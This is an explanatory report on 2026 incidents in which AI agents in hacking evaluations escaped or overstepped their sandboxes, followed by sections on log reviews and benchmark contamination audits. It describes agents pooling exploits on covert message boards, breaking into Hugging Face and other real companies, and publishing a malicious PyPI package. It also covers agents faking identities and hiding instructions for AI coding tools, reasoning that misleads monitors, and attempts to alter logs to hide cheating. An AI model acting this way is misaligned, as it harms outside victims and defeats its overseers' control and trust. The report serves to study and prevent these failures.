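These limits affect some findings more than others. The figure of 1,200 agents comes mainly from a simple text search for transcripts that mention the board, so it doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. Explanations of why the agents acted as they did depend much more on that judgement.

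### What the agents gained by pooling discoveries

An agent working alone loses what it has learned when its run ends, and it has no reason to try an experiment that could ruin its own attempt. The message board removed both limits. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed work by hundreds of others. Agents nearing the end of their runs agreed to risky experiments that could help only other agents.

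Some of those experiments were about the grader, which runs after an agent has submitted an answer and stopped, so an agent on its own can't observe it. Agents used the board to arrange for information about the grader to reach the others after they themselves had finished.

The agents also used each other's discoveries to break into Hugging Face. One found a way to read private files on the company's servers, a second confirmed and posted it, and a third was the first to run commands there. The share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% after the first of these methods worked.

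Most of the 700 agents therefore received a way into Hugging Face from other agents and did not have to find one themselves. This is a capability leak, because the test environment gave those runs a dangerous ability they had lacked. In one clear case, a GPT-5.6 agent took a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset. The credential was leaked data that also gave the agent access.

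It is harder to say how much the pooling contributed to the attack as a whole. Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack. If so, a single agent with enough time might have managed it. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They add that more experiments are needed to know how difficult those milestones were, and that some of the cooperation may have been a distraction. In one case, an agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. A fairer comparison would give one agent the whole group's budget.

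Even if Barry is right about the models, information still leaked between the runs. Suppose a model can find a certain flaw in one run out of a thousand. If the agent that finds it can post its discovery, all thousand agents end the test with a working attack, instead of the one that would have it if the runs were isolated. OpenAI would also no longer be able to tell from a success what one agent could do, because ExploitGym scores individual attempts and some agents with the same task worked on it as a team.

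The leak also persisted after the runs ended. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access.

OpenAI had trained the persistent model while the first message board and its route to the internet were open, and its later review of training logs found that some agents had learned to use improvised channels. Wiping the server on July 6 deleted the notes but could not undo what the model had learned. OpenAI thinks this training probably made agents more likely to think of a message board in July.

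The evidence for that is circumstantial, and it fits a learned habit better than a remembered method. After discovering that it could write to the server, the agent that started the main July board took about seven hours to leave its first message. It did not know that other agents had set up a smaller board five hours earlier.

### Tasks that nobody had solved

The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible because the flaw it had to use could not lead to the flag. It may well have been right. Wang and colleagues warned when they published ExploitGym that some of the flaws might not be exploitable at all. They did not have a working attack for every task, since such attacks are extremely hard to write. They noted that solutions are less likely to turn up in a model's training data if few complete ones are available. But without a working attack, evaluators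 can't easily tell an impossible task from a very hard one.

In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, despite many attempts. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than forty times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Wijk and colleagues cite a higher estimate, from ExploitGym's creators, that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Both figures may be right, because an agent can sometimes capture a flag through another flaw when the intended one cannot be exploited, and OpenAI was not running the check that rejects such captures.

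Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation, however. Agents that are stuck keep working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board. A model's response to failure also matters. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both often stopped early after judging that a flaw could not be exploited, whereas OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. ExploitGym gives no credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, so an agent that keeps trying on such a task can score only by cheating.

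Sealing a sandbox can make a task impossible, as it did with the spreadsheet task in May. Whoever seals a sandbox therefore also has to check that its tasks can still be done.

### Looking for solutions or studying the grader

OpenAI explains the attack as an attempt to cheat "by finding the solutions online". The press first described it the same way, with Fortune (2026) reporting the day after OpenAI's announcement that the agents had intended to steal the answers to their test.

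Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the AI grader worked. Within hours of the main board's creation, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the public paper about ExploitGym, so they also expected the second check, in which an AI grader reads the transcript. They were looking for a way to pass this check on tasks they could not solve.

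The two accounts overlap. On July 8, agents were asking one another for test material from Hugging Face, and the search for credentials began with one agent seeking access to a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym. But a search for answers doesn't explain why hundreds of agents joined the attack on July 11, when the method for producing the flags had already been on the board for about two days. The investigators' explanation of the attack itself is stronger, even though it relies partly on an AI model's reading of the transcripts.

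Locking away the answer key would not have stopped these agents, because they could already generate the answers. They looked for information about the grader at a company that had no part in OpenAI's test. Under their instructions, only the specified flaw would count, and the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined the attack because they expected it to help the other agents on the board.

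As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version of the test left out the second check and verified only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already worked out.

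## Tests connected to the internet: the Irregular and AI Security Institute cases

OpenAI's agents had to break through a package server to reach the internet. In two other sets of tests that became public the same summer, agents had internet access from the start, and in both sets they attacked real people or companies. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several large developers, left the connection open by mistake, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents access on purpose.

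### A fictional company with a real name

Irregular builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes thousands of runs across several models, usually with results due in 48 to 72 hours. In one scenario, the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a database the employee has no right to see. Irregular normally checks that the names it invents are not already in use, but it missed a little-known website whose domain name matched the one in this scenario.

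The instructions gave the model the company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated systems. In most runs the model stayed within those systems, but in a handful it targeted the real domain instead. The site lacked several common protections, and Irregular thinks most leading models could easily have broken into it.

Claude Opus 4.7 did so in four runs after it had trouble reaching the simulated target, and thereby obtained several hundred rows of a real company's production data. Anthropic added in a later assessment that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An OpenAI model also exploited a real website that shared the fictional target's name, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI (2026) knew of no effects beyond the site's own data.

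Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test with the same kind of name clash. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service while mistakenly connected to the internet. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reported that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the other company's internal systems.

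Irregular says that models from several of its customers attacked the same domain, so not every announcement adds a new victim. Irregular was also not involved in every case that summer. Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached the internet during another firm's test. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the model or the configuration was at fault.

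### A package, a scan and a case from January

Anthropic counted three more incidents in Irregular's tests. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 read a fictional company's instructions for new developers, which told them to install a software package that didn't exist. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To get the email address it needed to register there, it tried at one point to find money for a phone number. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

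PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it. One of them belonged to a security company that checks new packages for malware. Claude obtained credentials from that machine and used them to reach one of the company's databases.

In another incident, an internal research model could not reach its simulated target and scanned roughly 9,000 internet hosts for alternatives. It broke into one company's application using basic techniques. It stopped after it determined that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

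The last incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only in August, because its first search of old transcripts had missed the set that contained it. The model broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task. The four incidents spanned seven runs, and in each run a single agent worked for between 10 and 34 hours.

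Irregular maintains that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. That is consistent with the name clash, but not with Anthropic's account, in which the three incidents it first reported each had a different fictional scenario. All three involved the open internet connection.

### Why the open connection went unnoticed

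Anthropic attributes the connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Sabin reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for evaluations that typically used the internet. If that is right, Anthropic may have written a prompt for a test without internet access while Irregular was running one with it. Irregular says the access was unintentional, but also argues that some tests need controlled access to be realistic.

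Either way, the prompt didn't match the network, and nobody checked whether it did. An evaluator can check by trying to reach an outside site from the sandbox before the first run. Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, along with live monitoring and a more thorough review of network logs.

Irregular says its logs are hard to monitor because a hacking test is supposed to be full of attacks, so ordinary security tools flag almost everything a model does. These incidents were also rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. These are good reasons why someone reading transcripts might miss an attack on the wrong company. They are a weaker excuse when the test is meant to be offline, because any successful connection to an outside address then shows that containment has failed, whatever the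 agent was doing.

The two organisations that Anthropic had made contact with by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusion either. Anthropic began looking through its transcripts on July 23 because of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day.

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and is expanding its manual review of what models do. It also plans to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone could register a matching domain after the test was written. Anthropic has set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without the usual filters.

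### Internet access by design at AISI

From July 25 to 28, 2026, AISI compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises, and tested seven models on them. The agents had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a final flag. They worked in virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems, with the developers' filters switched off. AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

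OpenAI reports that the prompt identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits. The prompt did not specify what the agents were allowed to do on the internet.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions that AISI had not authorized. AISI counted 19 such actions, including two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
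|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for words connected with the exercise. It found a real open-source project, which it apparently took to be part of the task, and proposed a change containing malicious code. It then created fake identities to support the change, emailed both of the project's maintainers and left hidden instructions for any AI coding tool that might read the page.

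When somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and posted a supposedly independent review from a second account. According to the summary of its reasoning in AISI's technical report, it planned to wait a few minutes so that the two comments would not look coordinated.

The runs were not fully separate. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Its other unsanctioned action was to make a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, though there is no evidence that anyone contacted the server.

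AISI had isolated the machines, but the agents could still leave things for one another on GitHub, much as agents could on the package server at OpenAI. The 10 runs are therefore not 10 independent results. GPT-5.6 Sol's only affected run relied partly on something another agent had left behind, so it is poor evidence of what that model would do by itself.

### What AISI blamed, and what limited the damage

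AISI attributes the behavior partly to persistence. The agents had a difficult goal and kept looking for ways to reach it, including some that involved deceiving people. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going outside the intended scope. OpenAI's agents were in a similar position when they got stuck on unsolved ExploitGym tasks. However, some of AISI's agents behaved the same way with the correct instructions, so the faulty prompt cannot be the whole cause.

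AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access) because it was not clear that a model with alignment training needed that instruction. AISI had also judged that giving earlier, less capable models internet access was an acceptable risk, and it concedes that it did not revisit that judgement soon enough.

On the morning of July 28, general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI ended all the runs within an hour. By then, agents had been acting outside the range, on and off, since July 25. The alert depended on one agent's use of an unusual network. Ordinary visits to GitHub might not have stood out, because agents were allowed to go online to fetch tools.

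People outside AISI stopped the worst attempt. SC Media identifies Sinan Can Demir, 24, as the person who warned the project's maintainer about the malicious code. The maintainer refused to accept the code. A member of the public tried it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

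No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's own systems. The sandbox worked as AISI had designed it to, but it protected only AISI and left everyone else exposed to the agents.

AISI now requires a justification for each decision to grant internet access. It is adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block actions, and checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route.

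In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguishes three failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's and Meta's models were connected to the internet by accident, and AISI deliberately allowed access. In his view, the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

However, monitoring is much harder at AISI than at Irregular. A monitor for an offline test only has to detect outside connections, but one for AISI's test has to determine whether an agent connecting to GitHub is downloading a tool or attacking a project.

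### How real systems came to look like props

Anthropic points out that a realistic-looking target is not clear evidence to the model that it has left the simulation, because hacking tests commonly include realistic details. If the model is also told in the prompt that it has no internet access, it has a reason to treat anything it can reach as part of the exercise.

Early in the run that led to the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 recognised in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the genuine organisations that certified its secure connections. It also took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged them. When automated scanners began to install the package, it mistook them for scripted characters.

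The false statement about internet access in Anthropic's prompt only partly explains Opus 4.7's behaviour. In all four of its runs, the model eventually recognised that it was attacking a real company, but it never stopped because of this. In two runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Correcting the statement would not have made clear what the model was allowed to attack, because the prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were in scope, although AISI's prompt contained such a list and it was not enough.

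AISI had deliberately connected its test to the internet, but Mythos 5 still called the people it was targeting "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasons the model gave. For example, the model often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool. But a human programmer who uses such a tool would have the same file, so it isn't evidence either way.

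This kind of error is easy to make in a hacking test because some of the people and companies in it really are invented. Irregular's scenario included a fictional company, and AISI's ranges imitated real networks. An agent that looks for a reason to continue can nearly always find one in such a setting, and the designers can't remove every such reason without making the test unrealistic.

### Anthropic's first explanation

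In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to faults in the test set-up and how it was run, and only secondarily to the models' alignment. The models had been given false information and an open path out, so they did not need to break out of anything. They pursued only the task they had been set, and the newest of the three stopped when it identified its target as real. Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks.

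Some outside experts took a similar view. Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, called these "preventable security mistakes" in the Axios article *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, is more troubled by the models' behaviour, because agents from several developers took routes that their operators had not authorised, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this.

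The operational explanation is convincing about how the models got access, but it explains their conduct less well. If Irregular's sandboxes had been sealed as intended, none of Anthropic's four incidents would have happened, whatever the models were inclined to do. But an open connection doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company, while Anthropic's research model and, by Google's account, Gemini stopped. It also doesn't explain why Mythos 5 tried to hide what it had done at AISI, when Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own incidents.

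In July, Anthropic wrote that how far Claude went in the PyPI case fell short of ideal behaviour. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and that it had relied too heavily on their stated beliefs.

### What incident reports can establish

Irregular's sandboxes could reach real companies, and agents in AISI's separate virtual machines could pass accounts to each other through GitHub. A single documented incident is enough to prove that such a path exists, so an evaluator with a similar set-up already has reason to check for the same paths.

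Reports can also establish who acted, since transcripts, accounts and network records can confirm one another. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) report high confidence that AI agents carried out the attacks in the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases, but only medium confidence in the explanations. Anthropic, for example, changed its mind in its reports about why its models had acted, but not about what they had done. A transcript records the reasons a model gave, but it takes an experiment to find out whether those reasons drove its actions.

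Incident reports are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen. Irregular's figure is below one in 10,000 simulations, and AISI's is about one in 12 runs. This more than 800-fold difference does not measure the effect of granting internet access. Irregular's figure covers a broad class of simulations and includes only the incidents that somebody later found. AISI's covers one difficult evaluation, in which some runs had faulty prompts and more than a third used the model that caused most of the incidents.

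Even AISI's count leaves the rate of out-of-scope actions uncertain. The five models that took none had only 44 runs between them. If those models shared the same underlying rate and the runs were independent, a rate as high as 7% would still not make zero out-of-scope actions very surprising.

The published cases are also a biased sample, because they include only what somebody noticed and chose to disclose. Willison quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Google did not think its three break-ins warranted disclosure, because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped when it recognised a real company. Google had known about the break-ins since July and confirmed them in September, after the newspaper asked. If other developers apply the same standard, the public record will omit many cases in which a model stopped by itself, which will make models look more reckless than they are. The record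 also omits attacks that nobody has noticed, which makes the problem look rarer than it is.

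## What reviews of past test logs found

Developers can search the transcripts of old tests for attacks that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic searched its transcripts twice in the summer of 2026 for attacks on real systems. OpenAI searched its training logs to find out where its agents had learned the behaviors they showed in the Hugging Face attack.

### Anthropic's two searches

Reviewers first choose which transcripts to include, then filter them for signs of problems and read whatever the filter flags. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling finds common problems but usually misses rare ones. If 6 runs in 141,006 contain an attack, a reviewer who checks a random 1% of the runs has about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. A reviewer who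 checks 10% would still miss all six more than half the time.

In its first search, Anthropic selected 141,006 hacking-test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and within a day it had found three incidents involving six runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company relied on an AI agent to search the runs to save time. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that had also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, which was then seven months old.

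The first search depended on Anthropic knowing which runs had been online, but the incidents had happened because it didn't know. The second search instead looked for signs of an internet connection in the transcripts themselves. It covered about 481 million transcripts, many from training or from tests unrelated to hacking. A first filter looked for public IP addresses, web addresses and similar signs, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. One person would need roughly 380 working years to read these at five minutes each, so Claude read them. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

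Finding all four incidents is only weak evidence that the search works well. A method that misses half of all such cases would still find all four one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Hiding invented incidents among the transcripts would give a better estimate of how many the search misses.

The filter was also designed to find only leaks that involved internet access. OpenAI's agents exchanged their first notes through a package server inside the company. A transcript of such an exchange need not contain any public address, so the filter could miss it. Anthropic's conclusion also doesn't rule out milder cases. In an August scan of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found that models had made use of various faulty sandbox configurations, though none had broken out of its sandbox or compromised an outside system.

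METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and promised a more detailed update. Anthropic's first search is a reason to wait for that update before relying on the result.

### Why the rates differ so much

Anthropic's first search gives a rate of about 1 in 23,500 runs. In AISI's test, 10 of 122 runs (8%) included out-of-scope actions, which is about 1,900 times as often. But the rate depends heavily on which runs are counted:

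| Source of the count | Affected runs | Runs or transcripts counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first search | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, second search | 7 | about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI, all seven models | 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |

Anthropic's two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, although the second search found only one more affected run. Most of the difference comes from adding hundreds of millions of transcripts, many from work unrelated to hacking.

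Anthropic's rates are not comparable with AISI's, mainly because the agents' internet access differed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI gave its agents access deliberately, which was standard in its hacking tests at the time but no longer is. In Anthropic's runs the access was a mistake, and Claude was told in the prompt that it had none, so in many runs it may never have discovered the connection. If Claude discovered it in only 600 of the 141,006 runs, it attacked a real system in 1% of those 600.

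The tasks and models also differed. AISI ran one difficult evaluation on models from several developers, while Anthropic searched a large collection of tests of its own models. All the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted many hours, and a ten-minute run gives an agent far less time to go wrong. Anthropic counted break-ins to real systems, whereas AISI counted any action it had not authorised, such as making a server reachable from the internet.

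An evaluator planning a test needs to know separately how often a supposedly sealed sandbox is open and how often a particular model misuses an open connection on a particular kind of task. Anthropic's figure combines the two rates. AISI's figure estimates the second, but for a single evaluation in which some prompts were faulty.

The chance of an incident also grows with the number of runs. If each run independently has a 1 in 23,500 chance of an incident, 10,000 runs have about a 35% chance of producing at least one. At the rate AISI observed for Mythos 5, ten runs would have about a 90% chance. Real runs are not fully independent, however. Four of the six incidents in Anthropic's first search were attacks on the same company, and some of AISI's agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

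An evaluator needs about 3,000 runs in a row without an incident to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 will go out of scope. AISI's whole comparison had 122 runs, so evaluators will have to rely partly on old logs, and those logs need to record what each run could reach.

### What rose during OpenAI's training

Both companies train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If the grader rewards cheating, the model learns to cheat. Reviewers can use training logs to check whether a bad behaviour became more common during training.

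OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's review of its training and evaluation logs. AI monitors checked the actions, outputs and written reasoning from millions of attempts. OpenAI had adjusted the monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour it had seen in the incident.

The monitors found that agents increasingly probed their environment during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The agents searched for hidden files or grading code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. In one example from OpenAI, an agent had to set the time on a post on a mock social media site, but the site had no way to do this. The agent looked around, found that its browser had administrator privileges, and used them to change the time, and the grader rewarded it.

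Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply, though they were still rare. OpenAI thinks the behaviour carried over from tasks in which agents were supposed to work as a team, using a tool the company had provided.

These trends come from one training run, and the way OpenAI built its monitors could exaggerate them. A monitor tuned to detect a finished model's behaviour may detect it more easily late in training than early on, when the model's wording was different.

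### What did not rise during Anthropic's

Anthropic searched its training logs for biased reasoning, one of the faults it had identified in the incidents. Its classifier, an AI model instructed to sort attempts, flagged those in which a model recognised a constraint, gave reasons to disregard it and then broke it.

| Model | Early in training | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
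| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

None of the five models ended with a higher rate than it started with. Most of these cases were mild. The most common form in Mythos 5's training, at 42% of flagged attempts, was the model deciding that a violation was acceptable because the tests would not check for it.

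Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training attempts for the excuse the model had used in the PyPI attack, that nothing around it was real. In about 0.025% of attempts, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it this way. Most cases came from tasks on mock websites, where a fault sometimes made the intended solution unavailable. The model then guessed large numbers of passwords, for example, or reset other people's accounts. It was right that the websites were simulated. Anthropic suspects that so much training in simulations may have biased its models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure.

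### Can tests and training tasks teach bad habits?

The two companies' findings are compatible. OpenAI tracked actions that its graders sometimes rewarded, while Anthropic tracked a way of arguing, which graders that check only the result do not directly reward or punish. Both found misconduct in tasks that the model could not complete as intended. Such tasks are not unusual. During a month-long freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Human reviewers had earlier dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in use longer.

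OpenAI's logs suggest that a broken training task can teach a habit that reappears in a later test. Running a test does not change the model unless the developer trains on the results, but OpenAI trained and tested its agents in the same research environment, so a habit of examining the package server, learned in training, was also useful in the hacking tests. The logs are better evidence that agents became more willing to probe than that they gained a new ability. Agents probed more often, but an agent that rarely probed at first may have been able to all along. The model's general skill also grew during training, and the logs alone can't separate the effect of that growth from the effect of the rewards.

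Anthropic's result shows that training on imperfect tasks does not inevitably make biased reasoning more common. But the rate stayed near 2.5%, so training did not remove it either. The rate in training also doesn't reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards. Late in training, Opus 5 was if anything more likely than Mythos 5 to excuse reckless acts on mock websites as simulated (0.21% of attempts against 0.14%), yet it behaved better in Anthropic's later simulations of the incidents. Anthropic is unsure how closely the mild cases in training relate to what Mythos 5 did on the real internet.

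### How a transcript can mislead its reader

A model's written reasoning can mislead the reviewer as well as the model. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, built mainly to catch sabotage, on the incident transcripts. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model repeatedly wrote that the internet was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

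However, removing the reasoning does not work in every case. In the transcript of Anthropic's internal research model, the monitor reacted only to passages where the model wrote that it had caused harm. Without those passages, the monitor would probably have missed the incident. A reviewer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and examine anything that either run flags.

Written reasoning may also become less informative. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its training runs had accidentally trained on the models' reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is considering.

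Even an accurate transcript records only one of the ways a run could have gone. The research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company, and in July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. Anthropic later replayed the run many times from that moment, letting the model take up to ten further actions in each replay. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

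OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader. None of the observed attempts to alter tool-use records changed the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors read. Reviewers can guard against more successful attempts by comparing a transcript with network logs stored where the agent can't reach them.

Both companies also used AI models for most of the counting. Anthropic's staff read flagged cases but could not check every classification. The company is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, since a classifier that is too strict or too lenient affects both sides of a comparison. By that reasoning, the flat trend in its training logs is more trustworthy than the 2.5% figure.

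Outsiders could check some of this if they had the transcripts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied on Anthropic's written report alone, so it can't confirm what the logs contain. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it redacted nothing. METR has much wider access for its separate investigation of the four Claude incidents, including to transcripts from outside the incident period and to staff who may share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on the arrangement in October. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents.

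## Audits of leaked test questions, answers and evaluators' records

Anthropic and OpenAI searched their logs for agents that had got out of a test. Other auditors check whether models have had access to test material. A model that has seen a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) can score well by remembering or copying the answers, a problem researchers call benchmark contamination. The material may be in the training data, on web pages that the model finds during the test, or in the task's own files, and auditors need a different check for each.

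### Copies in the training data

Developers can search their own training data for benchmark questions. According to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025), Brown and colleagues were among the first to do this, in 2020, by looking for word sequences that appeared in both. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a similar scan, for shared eight-word sequences, of the training data for a family of open-source models. The developers compared the data with 208 benchmarks and deleted 197,149 matches, most of them near-exact copies, but only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report scores. Anyone who tests the models on one of the other 190 can't assume that its questions were absent from the training data.

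Word matching misses reworded or translated questions. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia used looser measures of similarity to pick out suspicious samples and had a language model judge each one. Nvidia then removed 20,671 samples from the data for the later stages of training. These made up about 0.09% of that data but matched 6.0% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks Nvidia checked.

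A faulty scan can make contaminated data look clean. The first version of the tool used for *Olmo 3* (2025) failed to remove one reading benchmark because of a processing error and mishandled another because of its unusual format.

Canary strings let developers filter out a benchmark without having a copy of it. They can also help show that a benchmark has leaked into training data, because a model that can recite its canary string has almost certainly trained on a file containing it. Both uses fail if people copy the questions without the string. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports many such copies on Hugging Face. Some users had cut the canary strings out of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and GPQA, two tests of expert knowledge.

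Even an intact canary string protects only the benchmark's own files. Many coding benchmarks reuse real bug fixes from public software projects, whose maintainers have no reason to add the string.

### What models can recite

Outsiders usually can't see a model's training data, but they can check whether the model knows more about a task than they have told it. They have done this with SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models have to fix 500 real bugs from public Python projects. OpenAI released it in 2024, and it became a standard measure of coding ability.

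OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorized details of every task. GPT-5 had the official fix and up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A judge model rated how much new detail came out, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away the answer in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced official fixes or exact task descriptions for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate.

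In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), researchers gave each model a task's ID and a few facts about the bug, but no code, and human experts judged what it recalled. Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks. On more than 18%, it recalled parts of the actual fix or details of the tests that check it. The 18% figure is firmer evidence of leakage, because a model that knows a popular project well might guess which file a bug is in without having seen the fix.

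Remembering leaked answers helps a model most on unfair tasks. Engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One task required a new function to have a particular name that the description never mentioned. A good programmer would probably fail it, but a model that remembered the original fix would pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one of them its reasoning drew on the project's later release notes. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

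### What an audit that finds nothing proves

A model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it, so researchers have developed statistical tests for subtler signs, such as unusual confidence. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three of these tests on 25 models. The tests were correct in only 201 of 335 cases.

One part of their study shows why. It covered 32 cases, in half of which the model had trained on the text in question.

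- CoDeC shows the model another example from the same dataset and checks whether its predictions improve. If they don't, the model may already know the dataset. CoDeC flagged all 32 cases, so it was right about half of them.
- LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect text with similar text that the model has never seen. It was right in 28 cases, but auditors rarely have such text. If the two sets differ in style, the method can mistake the difference for memory.
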